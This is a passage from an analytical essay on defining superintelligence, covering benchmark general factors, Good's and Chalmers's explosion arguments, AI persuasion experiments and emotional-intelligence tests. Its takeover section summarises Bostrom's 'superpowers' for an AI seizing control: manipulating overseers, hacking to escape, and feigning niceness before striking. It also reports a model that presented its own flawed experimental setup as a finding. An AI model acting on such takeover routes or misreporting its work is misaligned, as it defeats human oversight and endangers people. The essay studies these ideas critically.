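Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which exceed the ordinary human standard in at least one ability and fall below it in others. Schneider puts current chatbots in this class. To match a normal person, they would have to improve in some respects and be "dumbed down" in others. People who expect a machine that behaves like an ordinary person to signal that superintelligence is close may therefore never see one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel like the idea better than the name, which echoes "savant syndrome", a label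 that many autistic people find objectionable because it feeds a stereotype about them.

They think a savant-like system is much more likely than a general superintelligence, and they expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. That difference is a good reason to expect different mistakes, but a weaker reason to expect that people will always stay ahead somewhere. Chess programs work very differently from grandmasters, and strong players could once exploit their peculiar weaknesses. The programs still play strangely in some positions, but no human can now beat the best of them.

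### Whether humans are general

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) objects to treating humans as the model of general intelligence. It calls this circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans have it. Evolution made us good at what our survival depended on, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier than walking for computers.

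Their best-known example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. They say he is good at chess only by human standards. It is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does.

The chess example shows that the best human performance can be far below the best possible, but not that people lack generality, which depends on how many kinds of thing someone can do. A person who plays chess, cooks and writes letters, all badly, is both general and mediocre. The example also relies on chess having a single scale of its own, which nobody disputes.

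LeCun had already said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains are approximate Turing machines, which can in principle carry out any computation, so they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He added that it is amazing that a species evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the 747. Elon Musk publicly agreed.

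Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are general in neither sense. They think it is far from obvious that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, but even if it is, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots."

They are right that the Turing machine argument proves little. A laptop with unlimited memory and time could carry out any computation, so this kind of generality does not distinguish a person from a laptop. Kelly made much the same objection in 2017. But the claim that people can solve only a "tiny fraction" of possible problems is a weaker objection to human generality than it sounds, since almost all possible problems are patternless and nobody would want to solve them. Hassabis's point about inventing chess and aircraft is stronger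 than the Turing machine argument because it concerns the range of things people have actually learned to do.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They summarise it as the result that no single general-purpose method works best for every problem. The theorem covers methods that search a finite set of options and never try the same one twice. Any two such methods do equally well on average across every possible way of assigning values to the options, if all the assignments count equally.

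If three closed boxes may each hold a coin, there are eight possible arrangements. Whatever order a searcher opens the boxes in, even if the contents of the first decide which to open next, the searcher will have found at least one coin after one box in four of the eight arrangements, after two boxes in six, and after three boxes in seven. Experience doesn't help with prediction either. If the first two boxes hold coins, two arrangements remain, and the third box holds a coin in only one of them, so predicting a coin is right as often as predicting an empty box.

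Learning fails here because all the arrangements count equally, so the contents of two boxes give no information about the third. In ordinary life they usually do, because whoever put coins in the first two probably put one in the third.

The theorem supports the claim that neither people nor machines are good at all possible problems, but it does not rule out a machine that beats people at every task people care about. Such a machine would only have to do worse than people, on average, over all the other problems, nearly all of which are as patternless as the boxes.

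Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that concentrates its energy on a few tasks should beat one that spreads the same amount over many. They doubt that an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either job, unless it had specialised parts inside. This is plausible, and they note that training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse when the tasks compete. But they are comparing a general machine with a specialised one, and a superintelligence only has to beat people. With enough computing power, a general system might do both jobs better than any human while losing to a specialised machine at each.

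Their proposal is closer to the usual idea of superintelligence than their argument suggests. "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" would be able to adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and also to learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly it learns and do not require it to be good at everything at once, but a system that fit this definition could still surpass people in any domain it adapted to. The measure also needs a criterion for success in each domain, since nobody can time how long a machine takes to learn to comfort people without knowing when it has succeeded.

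### Weights and dominance

An example with two domains illustrates the problem with weights. Suppose people score 60 out of 100 both at proving theorems and at comforting a friend. System A scores 95 at proving theorems and 40 at comforting a friend, and System B scores 95 and 61.

| | Proving theorems | Comforting a friend | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
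| Humans | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System A | 95 | 40 | 67.5 | 51 |
| System B | 95 | 61 | 78 | 67.8 |

Suppose an AI system, A, is better than people at proving theorems but worse at comforting. A is smarter than people if the two skills count equally, but less smart if comforting counts for 80% of the total. The result changes when theorem proving counts for about 36%, so weights of 30% and 40% give opposite answers, and no fact about A or about people makes 30% the worse choice.

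System B avoids the problem because it scores higher than people in every domain, a property called dominance. It therefore beats them under every weighting, and also under rules that are not weighted averages. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention rules that would give a low overall score to a system that is very bad at something important. The harshest such rule would count only a system's worst score. Under that rule, A would get 40 and lose to people, but B would get 61 and still win. B might score very differently under Model X and Model Y, but it would score above humans under both.

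Dominance also requires fewer assumptions about the scores, because it depends only on who did better in each domain. A weighted average has to treat the gaps between scores as real quantities, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that scoring 6 out of 10 on a maths test does not make someone 50% better at maths than a person who scores 4. However, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" humans, and B leads in comforting by only one point. Specifying how big a lead has to be again requires meaningful units.

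The objection about weights therefore does not defeat the claim that a machine is superior in every domain. But most definitions require superiority only in "virtually all" domains, so the weights matter again. If a system beat people in 97 domains out of 100, few people would care if the other three were card games, but many would deny that it was superintelligent if they were raising children, comforting the dying and judging evidence in court. Even the figure of 97 depends on whether card games count as three domains or one.

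Dividing domains more finely can also reveal losses. B's score of 61 for comforting might be the average of 80 for strangers who write to it and 42 for a bereaved child in the same room. If people score 60 at each, B no longer dominates. An image classifier that beats people on ordinary photographs also loses its lead once doctored photographs count as a separate domain. In the extreme case where each question is its own domain, a machine dominates only if it never fails where any person would succeed. No human expert meets that standard even against beginners, so somebody has to choose how finely to divide the domains.

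Finally, each domain needs a criterion before anything can be scored on it. The scores of 61 and 60 for comforting a friend depend on how comforting is marked, and a machine that dominates by the friends' ratings might not dominate by therapists' ratings.

### Uneven profiles in late 2026

Current AI systems look more like A than B. The AI company Anthropic released two versions of a new model on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing they solved two open problems in black hole physics. They also took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so a computer can check every step.

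The same model does much worse at ordinary paid work. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a different weakness. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, the model guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of saying it did not know.

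These results do not describe a single system, since the guessing rate comes from another company's model. They also involve different comparison groups. A professional in the relevant trade did each freelance project, and no single person could do all of them well, so Fable 5.2 might beat a randomly chosen adult on most of the projects it failed. The 59% guessing rate has no human figure for comparison. People bluff too, so the rate shows a weakness but not that people would do better. Results on the Remote Labor Index are also changing fast. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

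Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, used a clearer human standard. They gave leading models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

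Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for an employee.

People also disagree about which domains to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, finance and law. They left out government and real estate because they wanted the domains where frontier AI will matter most, and criticise rival tests for choosing domains by their share of the economy. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they call it bad at software engineering, so a firm that only needs software would want a different ranking. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*,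 Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the writer Ethan Mollick has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

The most direct test of a single scale is to place people and models on it together. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) tried this and ran into conflicting rankings. Most people solve certain abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single score per test-taker can't reproduce both rankings.

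The Policy Lab therefore used four numbers. On scientific knowledge, the best models were above every human group, including committees of experts. On one set of science questions, the best model scored 94.6% and experts in the field 81.2%, though the Policy Lab thinks this reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On abstract puzzles, the models were probably ahead of the average person but behind experts. On long practical tasks, they were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist in the summer of 2026. The fourth number covers older question-answering tests that nobody has run on the newest models, so it is a poor measure of them.

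This is good evidence of an uneven profile, but the details are uncertain. The Policy Lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test, and four of its ten statistical runs placed the human groups differently. The finding is also weak evidence that the unevenness will last, because the Policy Lab expects the best models to overtake the top human group on the puzzles by mid-2028 if recent trends continue.

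### The general factor in benchmark scores

Benchmark results also provide the best evidence for a single scale, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 means that two tests rank the models identically. The correlation is almost as high between tests of different kinds (0.68) as between tests of the same kind (0.79).

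This agreement is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them, and a model scores higher for doing well on harder ones. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which fell short of the standard for Epoch's own staff, have the two highest scores.

Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single number per person, the "general factor", typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. The figure for AI models is often higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Even creativity tests show the pattern. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variation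 among 83 models across six creative domains, and that factor remains after controlling for abstract reasoning.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that a single number discards a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. This part of the case against a single scale is weaker for current models, because their scores on current tests are strongly correlated. Two reasonable ways of weighting the abilities will therefore usually rank these models in a similar order.

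Part of the pattern reflects time, because newer models are better at almost everything. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 versions of recent models that had all taken the same 12 benchmarks. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests had in common, and for 59.6% after Zhu adjusted for release date, though the sample was too small to measure the drop precisely. Zhu also tried to predict each model's results on tests of paid professional work from its results on the other benchmarks. A single average explained 77% of the variation and a three-factor description explained 81%, but the single average did better under another family of prediction methods. One number therefore captures most of the difference between these models, but probably not all of it.

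The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models designed for long reasoning appeared. The second figure is based on four models, so the evidence of a decline is weak.

Researchers do not agree on how many factors there are. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes one earlier study that found three factors and another that found two, including a general factor. The number depends on the models, the tests and the statistical method. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch's index, accept that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do.

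Even a perfect general factor among models would not show that they are equally strong relative to people in every domain. Suppose three models score 80, 95 and 99 at proving theorems, and 30, 40 and 50 at comforting a friend. Both tests put the models in the same order, so one number per model is enough to rank them. But if people score 60 on both tests, every model is far ahead of them at proving theorems and behind them at comforting a friend. One scale can therefore rank models fairly well and still fail when people are added to it. This makes strange intelligence compatible with a strong general factor, and the Policy Lab's results fit both.

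The general factor also does not explain why the scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker pattern in the scores. Anthropic's Claude models of the time were unusually good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, which seemed to match the company's priorities.

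The difference matters for domains that no benchmark covers. In a deep world, a model that keeps getting better at mathematics should also get better at comforting people, even if nobody trains it to. In a contingent world, somebody would have to train it to comfort people, and would first need a way to tell which of two attempts was better.

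## The view that the danger does not depend on superiority in every domain

A third group of writers thinks the main danger from such machines does not depend on whether abilities rise together, though that matters a great deal if a superintelligence has to surpass people at everything. A machine that far surpassed people at writing software, planning and breaking into computers could do enormous harm even if it wrote dull poems and could not comfort anyone. On this view, the word "superintelligence" does not need a precise definition, because the arguments about danger depend on a few abilities.

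### Intelligence as a label

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the loose usage in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that over thirty years humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. They argue that something about human brains explains the difference, and that "intelligence" can label it before anyone understands it well.

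People who hold this view define superintelligence by what a system can do, regardless of the process inside it. They argue that an AI that did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would transform the world, even if somebody insisted that it was not truly intelligent. They compare this to a forest fire, which burns people even if they know nothing about its chemistry.

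This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that an undefined thing cannot be dangerous. But people recognise a fire when they see one, whereas they would need to recognise dangerous AI before it did any harm, and they could not do that from the label alone. Yudkowsky and Soares mention some candidate abilities to look for, including scientific discovery, technological development, social manipulation and strategic planning. They also ask what would happen if AI outperformed humans in all domains, but the disaster they describe, in which machines cover the Earth with infrastructure and their waste heat boils the oceans, would require only the abilities they mention.

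### The one domain in Good's argument

Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by its superiority at every intellectual activity, but his argument for an explosion uses only one of them:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
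4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first step assumes much more than the third step needs. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough. The fourth step works only if each machine is better at design in particular, which Good does not state. Even then, it guarantees only a series of better designers. Their other abilities would improve only if those abilities came with skill at design.

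Breadth matters more to the benefits Good promised than to the danger. If people are never to need to invent anything again, the machine has to invent new medicines as well as new machines, or at least build something that can.

Good also discusses a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that the machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. His reply addresses a machine that fears being replaced, but not one that has no wish to improve.

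### Chalmers's version without intelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers makes the missing assumption explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). He first restates Good's argument using a measure of intelligence, then shows how to do without one. He replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is something we care about, and large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H. If people can also create systems with more G than they have themselves, both capacities will explode unless something intervenes. Chalmers suggests programming ability as an example of G and some specific reasoning ability as an example of H.

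If each generation of programs is 10% better at programming than the one before, programming ability grows more than a hundredfold over 49 generations. But Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, where a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The argument therefore depends heavily on what Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis", the assumption that the gains do not shrink like this.

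Chalmers defends his growth assumption by pointing out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed: Turing designed a computer, and the average person designed nothing of importance. One comparison between people is weak evidence about a long series of machines. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions lack support and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism.

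In Chalmers's version, the intelligence explosion could in principle start with a system far less intelligent overall than humans, as long as it could improve itself. Chalmers adds that humans are the clearest example of a system with this ability, and that less intelligent systems may not have it.

In this version, emotion and taste would improve along with programming only if each were an H, and Chalmers calls it a substantive question whether any given capacity is one. He finds the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and suggests that wisdom might be only weakly related to intelligence on some measures. But he points out that a designer can build something with a capacity the designer lacks. A program that was very bad at consoling people might therefore design another that was very good at it, provided the first could tell which of its candidates consoled people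 best.

Chalmers thinks that if an intelligence explosion fails to happen, the most likely reason is motivation. People might decide not to build such systems, or the systems might see that creating successors would not be in their interests.

### The abilities a takeover needs

Bostrom's 2014 book is more specific about which abilities matter. *Superintelligence 8*, another set of notes from the online reading group on the book, lists six "superpowers" that would especially help an AI trying to take control of the world. The table's last column is inferred from the uses Bostrom gives.

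| Ability | Use in a takeover | Does it involve reading emotion? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence | No |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Perhaps, to predict opponents |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, gaining support and influencing what people do | Yes |
| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, and escaping human control | Only to trick people into giving access |
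| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport | No |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the takeover | Not necessarily |

On this view, reading emotion matters mainly for social manipulation. Taste in art or writing plays no part, though technology research may require research taste, the ability to judge which problems and methods are worth pursuing before the results are in. The AI's own feelings play no part either, because an AI that manipulates a guard has to predict what the guard will do but does not have to feel anything.

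Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. The AI need not start with all six superpowers on his list, because an AI that was good at AI research could build the others. Bostrom mentions empathy and political acumen among the skills it might add. In a comment on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader suggests that the process could also start with social manipulation, since a sufficiently persuasive AI could get human AI researchers to help it.

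In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that gradually takes over the work of improving itself. It then makes a long-term plan and pretends to be nice while it prepares. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the start to remove opposition. Reading emotion would be most useful while the AI is pretending, when it has to notice which overseers are becoming suspicious.

An AI that is superior in only one domain can also lose its advantage if people shut that domain down. Another reader worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it came to own much of the world's wealth. Someone replied that governments would close the stock markets before that happened and make buyers sign for shares in person. Other domains would be harder to shut down, since people could hardly stop talking to each other or using computers.

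The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the idea that greater intelligence must bring greater power. Bostrom argues that a slight increase in mental ability gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and had no such effect. A superintelligence might therefore be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but without the dominance that a person has over a mouse. This objection is strong against the general claim that intelligence brings power, but weaker against the list of six, because the list names specific abilities, such as hacking and earning money, in which an elephant has no advantage over a mouse.

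### What the persuasion experiments measure

Persuasion is the most thoroughly tested part of social manipulation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or human persuader without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

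| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They then shifted opinion by 9.7 points, but the AI still beat them by about 4 points. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

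The AI was clearly better than expert humans at changing opinions by text, but its advantage probably had little to do with reading emotion. It wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

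The claims did not have to be true to persuade people, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study by many of the same researchers, found something similar with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models less accurate.

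Getting people to act may require something different from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of their two experiments, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers compared eight strategies, including stirring emotion, invoking the regret people might feel later, and helping people plan how to act. Presenting facts about the issue changed opinions the most but was the least effective way to get signatures. But all eight strategies raised the share who signed by 16 to 24 points, so the experiment gives little reason to think that emotional skill makes the difference.

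The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In the fourth experiment against human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, though these ratings may partly reflect a general sense that it had convinced them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), between 22% and 61% of people picked a sponsored book, depending on how the system promoted it, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

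All these experiments judge persuaders by what people do or say afterwards. This criterion is easy to apply and suits an argument about takeover, because an AI that wants a guard to open a door succeeds if the guard opens it. But it does not measure whether the persuader knew what anyone was feeling, so a machine can be superhuman at persuasion without being superhuman at reading emotion.

Outside paid experiments, the effects are much smaller. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for ordinary tasks. With some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by a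 single openly persuasive conversation.

Part of the reason is that 40% of people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. But those who encountered it more often were no more persuaded. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Even the strong effect of the AI's open persuasion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the team that tested the debaters contacted participants again five to ten months later.

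*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a small advantage in persuasion could be enough to seize power, because chatbots reach almost a billion people and gifted politicians have sometimes taken over countries in troubled times. The field experiment is evidence against covertly changing the minds of a whole population. It is less relevant to an AI that needs to persuade only a few people, such as the engineers who control its computers, and can choose when to try. These experiments did not test that case.

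How well an AI can manipulate people is also separate from how often it tries. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. The danger depends on both, since a very persuasive AI that never tried to manipulate anyone would pose little risk of this kind.

### Does the argument change the meaning of "intelligence"?

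Critics of Bostrom's book object that he uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that humans do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. Runaway growth seems to require the single quantity, because it assumes that the rate of improvement depends on how much intelligence there already is. The six abilities require the first, broader sense, since a machine that was only good at planning might be unable to hold a conversation. Bostrom's claim that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal is easiest to defend if intelligence is just planning skill. If no single sense supports every step, the steps do not form a single argument.

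In his version, Chalmers specifies the quantity that has to grow, which answers the part about growth. Programming ability would be enough. Several abilities could also improve together, each helping the others, though this is harder to establish than growth in a single ability.

Superiority in programming would not necessarily bring other abilities, such as hacking and social manipulation, so the link to each has to be argued separately. The link to hacking is easy to believe, because hacking depends largely on understanding programs. The link to social manipulation is less obvious, but the debating experiments give it some support. In them, general-purpose models working from written instructions beat people who had trained for years. But the models' developers had also trained them extensively on human language, so the experiments don't show that greater programming skill alone would make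 a machine more persuasive.

A separate objection is that a machine could be smarter than any individual without being a match for humanity as a whole. Some writers reserve the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI that could outthink all of humanity, and believe that people could build the weaker kind without everyone dying. The persuasion results concern individuals, so they do not show that an AI could out-argue a political party with thousands of canvassers, much less meet Bostrom's standard of exceeding the rest of civilisation.

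The difference may matter less than it seems. A company can run many copies of one AI, and if the copies coordinate well, it makes sense to compare them as a group with the people opposing them. Those people will probably be a small part of humanity, because humanity rarely coordinates. An AI of the weaker kind might also be able to build the stronger kind. But that is also a reason to distinguish the two, since people might still be able to control the weaker AI and deny it the computers it would need to build the stronger one.

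### A threshold for a ban

A loose concept is harder to use in a law. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

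This is close to the strict definition, and it suits a ban because it leaves useful narrow tools alone. The statement begins by saying that AI tools may bring great benefits. But if the danger comes from a few abilities, a machine could become dangerous long before it met the description. An AI with most of Bostrom's six abilities would fall short of the threshold if it were still worse than people at comforting the bereaved, raising children and editing novels.

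Recent results suggest that dangerous abilities can arrive before superiority in every domain. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's newest models could break into a well-protected simulated company network without human help. One of them was GPT-6.2 Astra, which had fallen short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee a few weeks earlier. A model can therefore be very good at one of the six abilities while still clearly below the statement's threshold. But nobody was actively defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could beat a company's security staff, let alone the rest of civilisation.

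Supporters of the statement can reply that it would prohibit development, which starts well before a finished system exists. If a company says it is trying to build superintelligence, a regulator could stop it before any model reached the threshold. This works as long as companies are open about their aims. A company that said it was only building a better programmer could continue, even though, by Good's argument, that is the most worrying kind of machine.

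The threshold would also be hard to apply because a regulator would have to show that a model outperformed everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks, including those where people disagree about what counts as a good performance. A company could dispute the finding by citing critics who preferred human poems. Disputes over taste could therefore delay the ban longer than disputes over the abilities that make a model dangerous.

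The alternative is to set a separate threshold for each dangerous ability, such as hacking or AI research. Regulators could then act on a model that is strong in some domains and weak in others. For hacking, the criterion would be fairly clear, since an intruder either gets into a network or does not. But these thresholds would also cover useful products, because a model that can find a weakness in a company's network can also help the company repair it.

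## What would count as reading emotions better than people do

It is much harder to judge whether someone has read an emotion correctly than whether they have broken into a network. Researchers have scored answers against a key written by psychologists, against the answer most people give, and against what the person being read says they felt. AI systems beat the average person by a wide margin when psychologists write the key. Their lead is smaller when answers are scored against the person's own report, and in one experiment neither people nor machines could tell how calm or excited a speaker felt.

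### Tests with an answer key

Psychologists use "emotional intelligence" to mean skill at recognising, understanding and managing emotions, and many measure it with multiple-choice tests. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to six AI models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took every test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. The human figure comes from the tests' original validation samples, which were collected years earlier and were mostly university students.

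In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The intended answer, relief, comes from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions depend on how people evaluate events, for example as welcome or unwelcome, expected or unexpected. The theory predicts relief when something unpleasant ends.

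The other tests have different sources for their keys.

| Test | What the test-taker does | Source of the key | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Picks the most effective action for someone in a difficult situation | Experts | 52% | 78% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Picks the most likely emotion, or its most likely cause | Appraisal theory | 60% | 78% |
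| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Names the two emotions in a longer story | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 67% | 85% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Picks the thoughts they would have in a stressful situation at work | A list of helpful and harmful ways of coping | 56% | 86% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | Picks what they would do about another person's emotion at work | Conflict management theory | 45% | 75% |

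Conflict management theory specifies when to use each of five strategies, including collaborating, compromising and avoiding the issue. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. The options include listening until he calms down, cancelling the meeting, and telling him the meeting is too important to miss. Each strategy is the correct answer to four of the twenty questions, so a test-taker who always chose the kindest-sounding option would lose marks.

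Only two of the five tests, the second and third in the table, are mainly about reading emotion. The models led by 18 points on each of them, and by 26 to 30 points on the tests of managing emotion. The wording of the last two tests probably accounts for some of that difference. People taking them are asked what they would think or do, so someone who admits that they would brood over a boss's criticism gets a lower mark. A model has no such habit to admit to and can choose the answer that looks best.

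The comparison is also with the average test-taker. If human scores follow a bell curve, about one person in twelve would match the models' average on the test that includes Alfonso, and about one in six would on the Geneva knowledge test. These results are good evidence that the models beat most people on these questions, but not that they beat everyone.

The models might have seen some of the questions before, because the full lists for three of the tests are online. Schlegel and colleagues provide some evidence that memory doesn't fully explain the models' scores. They had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests and gave the original and new versions to 467 people, who found them equally hard on average. Raters judged only 12% of the new scenarios to be very similar to an original one. But people scored 93% on the new version of the first test, compared with 69% on a short form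 of the original, so many of the new questions were too easy to be useful.

### When the majority sets the key

Some emotional intelligence tests use consensus scoring, in which the best answer is the one most people in a reference sample chose. The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, one of the best known, can work this way. An answer that 70% of the sample gave earns 0.7 of a mark, and one that 10% gave earns 0.1.

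Suppose a test question shows a video of a woman congratulating a colleague on a promotion she had wanted herself. In the reference sample, 70% say she is pleased for him, 20% say she is envious and 10% say she is ashamed. In fact she is ashamed, because she had told her family that the job was hers. A viewer who works this out from how she looks at her phone scores 0.1, while one who sees her smile and answers that she is pleased scores 0.7.

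If most people are usually right about emotions, consensus scoring will identify people who are bad at reading them. But it can't identify anyone who is better than the majority, because the highest score goes to a test-taker who agrees with the majority every time. Hardly anyone does that, because everyone has a few unusual opinions. So a machine that has learned the typical answers could outscore every individual without identifying any emotion that the majority missed.

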